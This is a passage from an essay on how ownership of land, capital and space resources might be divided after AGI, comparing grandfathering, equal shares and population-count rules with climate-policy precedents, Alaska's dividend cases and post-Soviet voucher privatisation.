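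Owners might say that they planned their lives around keeping what they had. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) argue similarly in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* that people in industrialised countries can legitimately expect to go on emitting at a high level, and that this expectation is morally permissible, though only with major qualifications. Somebody who bought shares before AGI could likewise expect an ordinary return, perhaps a very good one, but hardly anyone has made plans that depend on owning a galaxy.

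Bovens's defence is stronger because it applies even if owners would not suffer from a cut. It protects what people acquired fairly, and most existing houses, farms and companies would qualify on his account. That protection depends on how badly off everyone else would be. Bovens describes a lake where the authorities stop issuing boat licences once it becomes crowded. Newcomers miss out, but they can find another hobby, drive to another lake or save up for a licence. Countries without emission rights would miss out on industrialisation, so early users must give up some of their share.

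People born later would resemble the newcomers at the lake if they were comfortable and lacked only a star, but they would resemble the poor countries if they had to rely on charity for food. Even the comfortable ones would differ from the boaters, because someone living on wages might never save enough to buy in. Owners would also find it hard to justify their shares by good stewardship once AI managed everything they owned. Nobody has yet worked, improved or even visited the stars, so nobody can claim them on the basis of early use. Bovens's argument therefore supports letting people keep roughly what they had before AGI, but gives little reason to divide everything else in the same proportions.

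### If property rights simply continue

Trammell and Patel describe what would happen if existing property rights continued without much redistribution. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital were equally productive, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now.

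Trammell and Patel expect more inequality than that, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or energy. Company shares would gain far more, but 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well above 0.9. Private AI companies, which most people cannot invest in, might gain the most. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

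People born later would get what their families gave them. Suppose that in the example each present person has one child in year 30, and each of those children has two children in year 60. Everyone gives half of their shares to their children and keeps the rest.

| Family | Present person keeps | Child born in year 30 keeps | Each grandchild born in year 60 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 41 | 20.5 | 10.25 |
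| Other present people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The population has quadrupled, and one tenth of it still holds 82 percent of the shares. A grandchild in an owner's family has 41 times as much as a grandchild in another family, the same ratio as between their grandparents. If the owners had fewer children than everyone else, the gap would be wider.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that large families have broken up many fortunes. With artificial wombs and robot nannies, some rich people might have thousands of children and divide their wealth among them, but others would not, so great fortunes would remain. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts, which can leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. In their account, the future belongs to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and bind their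 heirs to do the same. A later child in such a family might receive an income for life but never control the capital.

Their main remedy is a progressive global tax on capital. They see a particularly good case for taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a bonus for every baby. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than what they spend themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. For people born later, the baby bonus matters most, because they would receive it whatever their parents owned.

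Such taxes would need international cooperation. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would then hold twice as much after around a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, or within a year if it is 100 percent.

In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes this starting point, arguing that labour's share of income falls to zero only in extreme cases. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new saving however much of it there is. Scarce land could prevent the second case, as could rapid progress, which makes last year's machines obsolete and forces investors to keep replacing them. Labour's share might then fall from 60 percent to 30 percent and stay there.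 Albrecht adds that as long as production still needs workers, a tax on capital hurts them too, because it leaves them with less equipment to work with.

If Albrecht is right, people born later could still become owners by working, as they do now, and grandfathering would do them much less harm. But AGI, as defined here, can do nearly all the work that people do, which is close to the case Albrecht considers extreme. Even if workers still received some share of income, people born later could not catch up if owners' wealth grew faster than anyone could save out of wages.

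*Dos Capital* accepts that inequality would grow without limit on Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but questions whether that matters. It argues that if everyone had a thousand times what they have now and nobody aged, it would be fine for some people to own galaxies, and a very small tax could provide for everyone else. It also notes that an inheritance tax would raise little if the rich stopped dying. One reader replied that resources are finite in the very long run. If a few people keep 99 percent of the universe and do not share it, the others may run out of energy after 100 billion years when they could have lived for 10 trillion. A permanent division of stars would have consequences on that timescale, even if they seem strange to worry about today.

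The small tax might also leave a large gap between generations. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* imagines that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year after AGI. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million after one year. A person born centuries later gets the same $50,000 but has missed the years of fastest growth. The essay suggests that the most striking inequality may therefore be between people alive at the transition and everyone else. Even people who had almost nothing at the transition could end up far richer than those born later. This assumes that humans remain the owners, which several critics of Trammell and Patel doubt.

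### Grabbing before the baseline date

Any rule that ties future shares to holdings on a certain date gives people a reason to increase their holdings before it. The scramble for control of AIs that Hubinger worries about is one example. Trammell and Patel, without endorsing the outcome, point out that anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future therefore has reason to accumulate capital as early as possible and take unusually large risks. Most who tried this would go bust, but people who are not already rich would have no other way to catch up.

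A firm that expects to receive permits in proportion to its emissions has a reason to emit more. Russian chemical plants had a similar incentive under one of Kyoto's trading mechanisms, although they earned credits for cutting pollution rather than receiving grandfathered permits. The plants could earn these credits by destroying certain waste gases, and the credits could be worth far more than it cost to destroy the gases. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that all the plants in these projects raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more of it brought them more credits.

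The usual defence is to choose a date that has already passed. When the United States created its market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, it gave power stations permits largely according to the fuel they had burned in 1985 to 1987, which they could no longer change. A single base year can still be unrepresentative. Knight gives the example of a cold country that received too few permits because the base year happened to be warm there. Knight would use a person's average emissions per year of life, which would also reduce the gain from a last-minute grab.

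Backdating would be harder for AGI. The most important companies may not exist yet, and a settlement that measured wealth in an earlier year would need a rule for who owned what people had built since. Backdating would also not stop a race for space, where the first to arrive might gain control regardless of the settlement's terms. For people born later, who could not have joined the race in either case, an earlier date would only change which of their predecessors got everything.

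### Zobel v. Williams

In 1980 Alaska decided to share some of its oil wealth with its residents according to how long they had lived there. In the first payment, each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state, so someone who had lived there the whole time would get $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the scheme 8–1 for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

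Alaska had argued that the payments would encourage people to stay, give residents a reason to see that the state managed the fund prudently, and recognise what people had contributed over the years. The Court held that paying people for past years was not a rational way to achieve either of the first two aims, and that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose. If a state could reward past contributions, it might also set university fees or hand out government jobs by length of residence.

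Owners after AGI might offer the same justifications for a settlement that gave them most of the stars. Such a settlement could not encourage investments they had already made, although breaking a promise to investors might discourage future investment. It would also be hard to defend as a reward for their contributions, since their wealth at the transition would partly reflect luck and inheritance.

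The case is a weaker guide to property that people already own, because Alaska was giving out public money, whereas a government that leaves a factory with its owner distributes nothing. The Zobels were also living citizens who could sue, and some justices relied on Americans' freedom to move between states, which has no obvious counterpart for people born later. Six years earlier, in *New Orleans v. Dukes*, the same Court let the city ban most pushcart sellers from its French Quarter while exempting those who had worked there for at least eight years. Those sellers had built their livelihoods around the trade, which is much closer to Knight's reason for grandfathering than to Alaska's.

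Alaska's scheme was also milder than grandfathering after AGI would be. A newcomer with one year of residence would have received a twenty-first of a founding resident's annual payment at first, and about half of it 20 years later. After AGI, owners' capital would compound, so a person who started with nothing could fall further behind every year.

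## Equal shares for everyone alive at the transition

After the Supreme Court struck down Alaska's plan to base payments on length of residence, the state paid every resident, including children, the same $1,000 in 1982. Equal shares would apply the same idea to the world's durable resources. In the example of 1,000 shares, each of the 100 people alive at the transition would start with 10.

### Nobody made the atmosphere

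In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research group, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and put Brazil, China and India near the top. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the institute had credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain objected in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) that no country has a greater right to the oceans than any other. They divided the absorption by population instead, which gave India, with about 16 percent of the world's people, about 16 percent of the absorption, more than it emitted. They proposed that countries that emitted less than their share could sell the remainder to countries that emitted more than theirs.

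The philosopher Peter Singer, in *One World* (2002), compares the atmosphere to a sink into which a village pours its waste. While the sink drains freely, nobody minds how much the others pour in. Once it starts to back up, the villagers have to divide what it can still take, and Singer sees no reason to start from anything but equal amounts. He put a fair share at about one tonne of carbon per person per year, when Americans were emitting more than five tonnes each and Indians about 0.3. Olle Torpman defends the same rule in *The Case for Emissions Egalitarianism* (2019).

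All of them rely on the claim that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a stronger claim to it than anyone else. This rules out one common reason for unequal shares, but it doesn't quite establish equal ones. Bovens would say that early users can gain a stronger claim without having made anything. Someone else might say that what nobody made belongs to everyone jointly, so nobody may take any of it without general consent. Equal division is the natural choice only if people want separate shares and nobody can offer a good reason for a larger one.

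The argument fits stars better than the atmosphere, since nobody made them or has begun to use them. It fits land fairly well, apart from buildings, drains and other improvements. It fits machines and software badly, because people made them. A supporter of equal shares could reply that AI companies trained their models on text that many millions of people wrote. That gives the public some claim to the proceeds, but people contributed very unequal amounts, and most of the world's children contributed nothing.

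### Dividing one good at a time

Simon Caney, who objects to grandfathering, also rejects equal per-capita emissions. In *Just Emissions* (2012), Caney argues that the rule ignores how other goods are distributed. People value emissions only as a means to things like warmth, food and transport, which some can get without emitting much. If one person lives beside a hydroelectric dam and another depends on coal, equal emissions leave the first with far more energy. If the first is also richer, healthier and better educated, it is hard to see why emissions alone should be equal.

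The rule resembles splitting a dead parent's silverware equally between two children when one has already received the house. One reply is that the silverware belonged to both children, so each is entitled to half whatever else they own, and the unfairness over the house needs a separate remedy. A more practical reply is that climate negotiators have no authority over land, schools or inheritance, so a fair division of the good they do control may be the best they can achieve.

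After AGI, the strength of Caney's objection would depend on how much the settlement covered. If it divided land, capital and energy as well as space, it would cover almost every source of income and so would not single out one good. The objection would be much stronger against a settlement that divided only space, since everyone would hold the same number of stars while a small minority still owned the factories, the AI companies and most of the Earth. A space-only settlement is also much easier to imagine, because it takes nothing that anyone already owns.

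### Different needs and different pasts

Equal shares of emissions can leave people unequally well off even if they are equally rich. Someone in northern Canada has to burn more fuel to keep warm than someone in Portugal, and a person with a serious disability may need more energy than either. If people can trade their shares, those who need more can buy from those who need less, but they then have to pay for a disadvantage they didn't choose. It would be better to meet special needs first and divide the rest equally.

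This objection loses most of its strength when the resource is the stars, because no known human need differs enough between two people to matter at that scale. Lovre calculates that if people divided all reachable stars in proportion to their present wealth, someone worth less than $10,000 would still get as many stars as 3 percent of the Milky Way contains. Equal shares would give that person about 79 times more.

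Needs might still matter over extremely long periods if people with less energy could not live as long. Extra stars would then remain useful to almost everyone long after extra houses had stopped being useful. People's needs would also be much more alike, which favours equal shares.

Another objection is that equal shares of what remains ignore what people have already used. Suppose two countries of the same size can emit 20 units in total, and one has already emitted 8 and the other 2. Dividing the remaining 10 equally would bring their totals to 13 and 7. To equalise the totals, the first country would get only 2 more units and the second would get 8. Singer thinks there is a good case for counting past emissions and presents equal future shares as a concession to rich countries. Opponents of counting past emissions reply that most of the early emitters are dead and that few of them knew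 they were doing harm.

Nobody has used up a star, so people can divide the stars without first correcting for what anyone took in the past. Dividing resources on Earth would require many such corrections. Some families own land because an ancestor seized it, and some countries grew rich partly by burning fuel that others can no longer burn safely. Giving everyone an equal share of new resources while leaving old holdings alone would be a concession to those families and countries, much like the one Singer describes.

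### Who would pay, and who would gain

In *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein found the rule attractive in principle but a crude way to help the poor. Permits would go to countries according to population, so a large country with many rich citizens could receive far more than a small and very poor one. The money would also reach governments first, and some of them might keep it. In their view, giving poor people money would be a better way to help them.

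They also thought that rich countries, above all the United States, would never agree. The country mentioned earlier has 20 percent of the world's emissions and 5 percent of its people. If the world issued permits for 30 billion tonnes a year at $20 a tonne, that country would have to cut its emissions by three quarters or spend $90 billion a year on other countries' permits.

Agarwal and Narain could answer that this money is a payment, not aid. If the atmosphere belongs equally to everyone, a country that uses more than its share is buying from the other owners, who are entitled to the price whether or not they are poor. That answer works only for people who accept equal ownership, and it doesn't help get a treaty through the US Senate.

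The complaint about targeting would be easier to answer after AGI, because a settlement could credit shares directly to individuals. A dictator could still confiscate the shares or tell people how to use them. Equal shares would still be an imprecise way to relieve poverty, since billionaires would get them too, but the poor would gain far more relative to their wealth. By Lovre's figures, the poorest 39.5 percent of people hold 0.5 percent of the world's wealth.

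Whether powerful countries would agree is harder to predict. Equal shares of space would not take away income anyone already has, which is an advantage over equal shares of emissions. But whichever country was ahead would give up the chance to take much more. Forethought expects that a country or company that seized enough resources in space could outgrow and dominate all the others without fighting them.

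Recent American policy does not point towards equal shares. Arena Magazine's *an american moon economy* notes that in 2015 Congress recognised private companies' right to own and sell resources from space. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the president called space a frontier for all humanity and also asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law. Under such a policy, American law would determine what citizens of other countries could own.

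An agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone knew who would win. A government that thought it had an even chance of getting everything or nothing might well prefer a guaranteed share, because a second galaxy is worth much less to it than the first. Once one government was clearly ahead, it would have little reason to accept the same agreement.

### The AI 2040 plan

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most detailed version of equal shares after AGI. The group describes its scenario as primarily a recommendation and lists its space plan under "Speculative Analysis". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040.

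In *Introducing Plan A*, people receive an equal share of income long before any share of the stars. AI takes over most office work in the early 2030s, and voters respond with a "citizen's dividend". It starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and rises with the world's computing power to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Other countries receive a share of the wealth for following rules set by the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. Most of the world's people would therefore depend on the goodwill of two governments for their share.

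The epilogue and its supplement on space deal with what happens after superintelligence. According to people who have responded to them, everyone alive would receive claims on space resources, which they could exchange for assets on Earth. One reader estimated each person's expected share at a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or roughly two galaxies the size of the Milky Way. A tenth of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers releasing resources in stages and making people wait before they sell, although it calls a waiting period somewhat paternalistic. Universal rights would forbid slavery and torture.

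The plan divides space equally but leaves wealth on Earth largely as it is, the combination most exposed to Caney's objection. The epilogue openly accepts that the rich end up controlling much of space because they can pay for it. A co-author has said that in practice people should leave most of these questions to AIs, but that the group wanted to sketch a concrete answer anyway.

### How trade could bring back the old distribution

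Suppose that in the example each of the 90 others sells half of their 10 shares to the ten owners. The owners buy 450 shares in total, so each owner ends up with 55 shares and each of the others with 5. The owners, who are a tenth of the population, then hold 55 percent of the resource, compared with 82 percent before the settlement and 10 percent just after it. If the others sold 8 shares each instead of 5, everyone would hold the same number of shares as before the settlement.

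Someone who sells a star at a fair price is no poorer for it, because they get a house or a company of the same value. Sales bring back the old inequality if people sell for too little, or if they spend what they receive while the buyers keep what they bought. Suppose a share sells for five years' income. Each of the 90 sellers receives 25 units for 5 shares. Each owner has to find 225 units to buy 45 shares, but those shares yield 45 units a year, which covers the price in five years. After that the owner keeps receiving the income forever, while a seller who spent the 25 units has nothing left from the half of the original share they sold. By the time the first group of later people is born in year 30, each seller has given up 150 units of income.

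Buyers also need something to buy with. If the settlement had divided everything, the owners would be no richer than anyone else on the first day and could bid only with their future income. If it divided space alone, they would still have their wealth on Earth. Let E be the value of everything on Earth, of which the owners hold 82 percent, and let S be the market value of all the claims on space. The largest fraction of those claims that the owners could buy outright is

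0.82 × E/S

The owners could afford all of the claims if the claims were worth half as much as the Earth, but only about 8 percent of them if they were worth ten times as much, even if the owners gave up everything else they had. A reader of the AI 2040 plan made this point informally, doubting that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

So the danger is greatest if claims on space are cheap at first and become valuable later, which seems quite likely. A distant galaxy yields nothing for millions of years, and most people would rather have something sooner. It may also be unclear for some time whether anyone will honour the claims, which would lower the price further. A few very patient buyers could then acquire a large part of the universe from people whose decision to sell was sensible by their own standards.

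If everyone expects people with wealth on Earth to buy up the claims after the transition, equal shares will encourage much of the same scramble beforehand as grandfathering does. The supplement warns that such a scramble would keep people from cooperating to reduce risk.

### Holders who would use their share badly

Some readers of the plan object that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another fears that if countries received space in proportion to population, a single dictatorship could rule as many as 10^52 future people. Giving the claims to individuals instead would help only if their rulers let them use the claims freely.

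Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that a settler might use a star system to create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, or might discover a way to destroy everything within reach. Even if this is very unlikely in any one star system, there would be so many of them that it would almost certainly happen in some. Punishment afterwards would be useless, since news of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy.

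The essay develops a suggestion from the AI 2040 supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, with enough power to overrule anyone in the resulting colony. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars and from doing the few things the universal code prohibited. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves. Forethought recognises that a badly written code might last forever, and that the nightwatchman would have to watch at least every large industrial site. The essay supports the idea only if there are strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce nothing beyond the narrow code.

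Such a code would prevent atrocities but leave the owner a great deal of freedom. A rule against slavery or torture would not stop someone from founding a society around a star and forbidding everyone in it to learn about any other way of life. Defenders of the plan reply that mutual tolerance has worked better than fighting over religion, and that few dogmas survive unchanged for thousands of years. Another reader doubted the second point, because a believer could ask an AI to keep them faithful.

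Nearly everyone affected by such a society would have been born after the division. A claim to an empty star gives its holder power over whoever is born there later. Some readers suggest a right to leave, but people who own nothing could use it only if somebody else took them in. Equal shares have an advantage over grandfathering here because they spread the power among billions of holders, so a person who leaves one star has many more places to ask.

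### Russian and Czech vouchers

Russia tried something close to equal, tradable claims when it privatised its state companies. From October 1992 it gave each citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange vouchers for company shares at auction, hand them to an investment fund or sell them for cash. Many people sold their vouchers quickly. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, making savings nearly worthless, and hardly anyone knew what company shares might be worth.

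The voucher auctions valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company, according to a calculation in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) by Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who had worked on the programme. In 1997, the year before it crashed, the Russian stock market was worth more than $100 billion. By then a few businessmen controlled much of the country's oil and metals.

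Critics of the AI 2040 plan fairly cite this as a warning, but vouchers were only one part of the privatization. Managers and workers could also buy large blocks of shares in their own companies on easy terms. Some of the greatest fortunes came from a later scheme, which a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented. In 1995 and 1996, banks lent the government money against its stakes in major companies. When the government didn't repay, the banks sold the stakes at auctions they ran themselves, often to their own affiliates.

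Czechoslovakia banned the sale of vouchers. Citizens who bought a cheap voucher booklet in 1992 could use its points only to bid for shares or to back an investment fund. Funds advertised heavily, and one promised to return ten times the cost of the booklet within about a year. People entrusted funds with roughly 70 percent of the points in the first round. Some managers then stripped the companies they controlled and left ordinary investors with little. Control became concentrated without anyone selling a voucher, because most people did not know how to manage shares and let the funds do it for them.

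People after AGI would be better placed than Russians were in 1992. Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would not have to sell a galaxy to buy food, and an honest AI adviser could explain what the galaxy might be worth. But most people would know even less about running a galaxy than Czechs knew about running a steelworks. They would probably leave it to AI managers, and control of those managers might matter more than legal ownership of the galaxy.

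### Banning sale

One critic of the epilogue would forbid people to transfer their shares, whether by selling them, pledging them for a loan or leasing them for a thousand years. Most countries already ban the sale of kidneys, and US law does not let people sign away their Social Security benefits. If a share of space determines how long its owner can live, selling it could mean giving up years of life.

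The obvious drawback of a ban is that it would prevent trades people would welcome. Someone with no interest in galaxies might want to trade theirs for a larger garden on Earth, and someone else might have a wonderful plan for ten galaxies but own only two. A ban would also prevent people who cared about using space well from buying out those who didn't.

A less drastic rule would let people sell what a share yields each year but never the share itself. In the example, each of the 90 could sell 5 units of this year's income to the owners and still have 10 units next year. Someone who made a bad bargain would lose at most a year's income. The rule would suit a resource like starlight, which renews itself, but not a store of fuel, because selling the fuel means selling the asset itself. The nightwatchman might make the rule fairly easy to enforce. In Forethought's sketch, people in different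 star systems could ask it to make their contracts binding, and it could refuse to enforce the sale of a share.

A waiting period is weaker still, but it addresses the clearest failure in Russia, where people sold their vouchers before anyone knew what they were worth. The wait would have to be long, because ten years might be enough to value an oil company but is far too short to value a galaxy that no probe will reach for millions of years.

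### What people born later would receive

Equal division among the living gives people born later no claim of their own. Compared with grandfathering, though, more of them would have parents with something to give them.

The table shows what each grandchild born in year 60 would receive if families had the same number of children as in the grandfathering example and gave them the same fraction of their shares. It does not include what sellers did with the money they received.

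| Rule | Grandchild in an owner's family | Grandchild in another family |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal shares, no sales | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Equal shares, half sold to the owners | 6.875 | 0.625 |
| Equal shares, no transfers of any kind | 0 | 0 |

If equal shares can't be sold, all the grandchildren are equally rich, though each has only a quarter of what their grandparents kept. Allowing sales makes the grandchildren of owners 11 times as rich as the others, compared with 41 times under grandfathering. Grandchildren outside the owners' families do better under any form of equal shares that permits gifts than they do under grandfathering.

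Under the strictest ban, shown in the last row, nobody may transfer a share. If nobody dies either, the original 100 people keep everything permanently, and parents cannot even give their children a star. A ban on sale therefore needs an exception for gifts to people who have no share. A buyer could exploit this exception by paying the parents for the child's loyalty and controlling the star through the child. But closing the loophole completely would exclude everyone born later, which is worse than some disguised sales.

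Under any of these rules, a child would start with nothing if their parents had sold or spent everything or refused to share. This is what Hubinger meant by saying that equal division turns the living into oligarchs.

The case for equal shares gives no reason to limit them to people alive when the settlement takes effect. Those people did not make the stars, and if that does not disqualify them from an equal share, it should not disqualify a child born 50 years later. To exclude the child, a supporter of equal shares has to argue either that the living came first or that people who do not yet exist can have no claims. The first argument is a form of grandfathering, and the second would at most justify making the child wait until birth.

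## Who is counted: cut-off dates, children and copies

The rule "an equal share for every person" is incomplete without a definition of who counts. A closed list counts only people born by a cut-off date. An open list adds each new person, and the resources are divided again. A family share goes to one person alive at the start, whose descendants then divide it among themselves.

Equal division among the living uses a closed list. The table below compares the three rules using the example of 1,000 shares. Under family shares, the amount each person holds depends on how many children people have. Suppose someone has three children in year 30, and each of those children has two in year 60. The family line then has ten members with 1 share each, while a neighbour without children still has 10 shares.

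| Shares per person | At the start | From year 30 | From year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, present people | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Closed list, people born later | none yet born | 0 | 0 |
| Open list, everyone | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Family share, line of average size | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Family share, line that grows to ten people | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

If all families are equally large, an open list and family shares give the same result. Otherwise, a larger family reduces everyone's share under an open list, but only its own members' shares under family shares. Suppose a couple has the first child born after the settlement. Under an open list, everyone's share falls from 10 to about 9.9. The couple and their child together hold 29.7, up from the couple's 20, and the other 98 people lose 9.7 in total. Under family shares, those 98 people lose nothing, and the couple and their child share the couple's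 20.

Family shares fit Steiner and Vallentyne's view that people who deliberately have a child should provide for it. But children don't choose how many siblings and cousins they have. If nobody made the stars, it is hard to see why one child should get 1 share while a neighbour's only child gets 5. These gaps might narrow over time, because most children have two parents, so family lines merge.

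An open list treats all children alike, but it lets each family's decisions about having children affect everyone else's income. A common fund could hold the stars and pay everyone an equal dividend, so stars would not have to change owners at every birth. A closed list gives its members the most certainty, but a child born the day after the cut-off gets only what somebody chooses to give.

### Which year's population

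Climate proposals face a similar choice. Under equal per-capita shares, as in Project Syndicate's *A Fair Deal on Climate Change*, a country's quota depends on its population in the year of the count. Dialogue Earth's *A shadow climate regime* describes a running count, in which each person's allowance shrinks when the world's population grows and rises when it falls.

Critics worry that a running count rewards countries for growing. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each and may emit a billion tonnes a year between them. One doubles its population and the other stays the same size. Under a running count, the growing country's quota rises from 500 million tonnes to 667 million, the other's falls to 333 million, and everyone in both countries gets 3.3 tonnes. If the rule keeps using the first year's populations, each country keeps 500 million tonnes, which gives people in the growing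 country 2.5 tonnes each and people in the other 5.

A frozen count works like a family share, with the whole country as the family, so newborns have to share what their country already has. This is hard on countries with young populations, which will grow for decades even if each couple has only two children. In *One World*, Singer therefore suggested using forecasts of each country's population at some future date. If the forecast for the growing country was 200 million, it would get 667 million tonnes from the start. If its population then reached only 150 million, each person would have 4.4 tonnes, so the country would gain by growing more slowly than expected. The weakness is that every government would want a high forecast.

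The incentive to grow is probably small in the climate case. Lall, Rajan and Schoder, in *A Global Incentive Scheme to Reduce Carbon Emissions*, propose that countries with above-average emissions per person pay into a global fund. If a country has P people and emits E tonnes, the world average is a tonnes per person, and the charge is G dollars a tonne, the country pays

G × P × (E/P − a) = G × (E − aP)

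Each additional resident lowers the government's bill by G × a, minus the charge for that resident's emissions. With a charge of $10 a tonne (G) and a world average of 5 tonnes (a), the saving is at most $50 a year. The government would keep this, so parents deciding whether to have a child would not receive it.

It would also be unfair to treat population growth as mainly a problem for poor countries to solve. *Population, climate change, and global justice* points out that the number of people does damage only in combination with how much each person emits, and that birth rates in richer countries are often below replacement level.

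The incentive to have children could be far larger after AGI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person per year. If parents controlled their children's dividends, and robots did most of the work of raising them, some people might have dozens of children for the money. A settlement could reduce this incentive by keeping each child's dividend in trust until adulthood. Around 1990, the energy researcher Michael Grubb similarly proposed counting only adults when allocating emissions. That would remove most of the parents' gain, but everyone else's share would still shrink when the children grew up.

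### What a birth costs other people

Bohn and Stuart (2011), in *Global Warming and the Population Externality*, estimate how much a birth costs everyone else when emissions are capped. In their model, the government auctions a fixed number of permits each year and divides the revenue equally among households. Each additional person leaves everyone else fewer emissions to use in production, which lowers their incomes. Parents don't take this into account, because most of the loss falls on other families.

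Bohn and Stuart calculate the tax that would make parents bear the full cost. In their main case, the tax per child is 5 percent of a parent's lifetime income just after the limit takes effect and 21 percent in the long run. The best population size, judged by the welfare of a typical household, is about a quarter of what people would choose without the tax. These figures reflect only one effect of having more people. Bohn and Stuart note that other economists find benefits, since more people may produce more ideas, but do not settle which effect is larger.

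After AGI, the cost to others could be a much larger fraction of income. In the example of 1,000 shares, nobody earns wages, and the first child born takes 9.7 units a year from other families, almost exactly one person's whole income. The benefit from new ideas would probably be smaller, because AI would produce most of them. But if capital multiplied quickly, everyone could keep getting richer while the population grew, and few people would notice the loss.

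A tax on births is a poor way to be fair to people born later, because it would leave the child in a poorer household. Bohn and Stuart mention an alternative, essentially a family share, in which the government gives households permanent private rights to the permit revenue. Parents would then take the full cost of having a child into account, because their own descendants would have to divide a fixed income. Bohn and Stuart doubt this would work in practice, since a later government could take the rights away, and parents who expected that would go back to ignoring the cost.

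### Charging children to their parents

Some writers on climate ethics would count a child's emissions against the parents' budgets. They argue that if emitting a great deal by flying is wrong, causing the same emissions by having a child should be wrong too. In *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009), Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax assigned each parent half of a child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and so on. They estimated that if emissions per person stayed constant, each child would add 9,441 tonnes of carbon dioxide to an American woman's total, 5.7 times what she would otherwise emit in her lifetime.

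That number depends heavily on what later generations do. If emissions per person fell steeply over the century, the same child would add less than 600 tonnes. The method therefore assigns a parent responsibility for decisions that great-grandchildren have yet to make.

Felix Pinkert and Martin Sticker, in *Procreation, Footprint and Responsibility for Climate Change* (2021), object that counting a child's emissions against the parents as well as the child counts the same emissions twice. Suppose everyone may emit 2 tonnes a year, and two parents and their child each emit that amount. The family has emitted 6 tonnes, which is what three people are allowed. If the child's 2 tonnes also count against the parents, the parents are over their limit even though nobody has emitted too much. Counting the child's emissions only against the parents would avoid the double counting, but then the child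 would have no budget, even as an adult.

Pinkert and Sticker also argue that the reasoning has implausible implications. A doctor who saves a patient's life causes all of that patient's later emissions, yet nobody thinks those emissions should count against the doctor. A defender could reply that the patient already had an emissions budget, whereas parents add a person for whom nobody had budgeted. This is a good reply for doctors who save lives, but it does not cover doctors who provide fertility treatment, because they also help to add people.

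If children's shares of durable resources come out of their parents' shares, the result is a system of family shares, and double counting is easy to avoid because each family divides what it has. People often argue that everyone should help pay for children, because children grow up to pay taxes and support other people's pensions. AGI would undermine that argument, because robots would support the old. The case for sharing the cost would then rest mostly on fairness to the children. Parents can reasonably bear some of the cost of choosing to have children, but a child doesn't choose to be born into a large family, which is a reason to guarantee every child some minimum.

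### The Alaska Native settlement

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 limited shares in new Native corporations to a closed list of people. Alaska Natives gave up their claims to most of the state. In return, according to *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, the corporations received $962.5 million and 44 million acres. There were thirteen regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. People qualified for 100 shares in their corporation if they were at least one quarter Alaska Native and born by the cut-off date of 18 December 1971, the journalist Meghan Sullivan explains. The Alaska Federation of Natives had approved the bill by 511 delegates to 56, according to *Annotated ANCSA* (2019).

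Natives born later generally had to wait to inherit shares or be given them by a relative. Few people gave shares away. Only about 900 of the more than 16,000 shareholders in Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeast Alaska, had joined through gifts before it opened its shareholder list.

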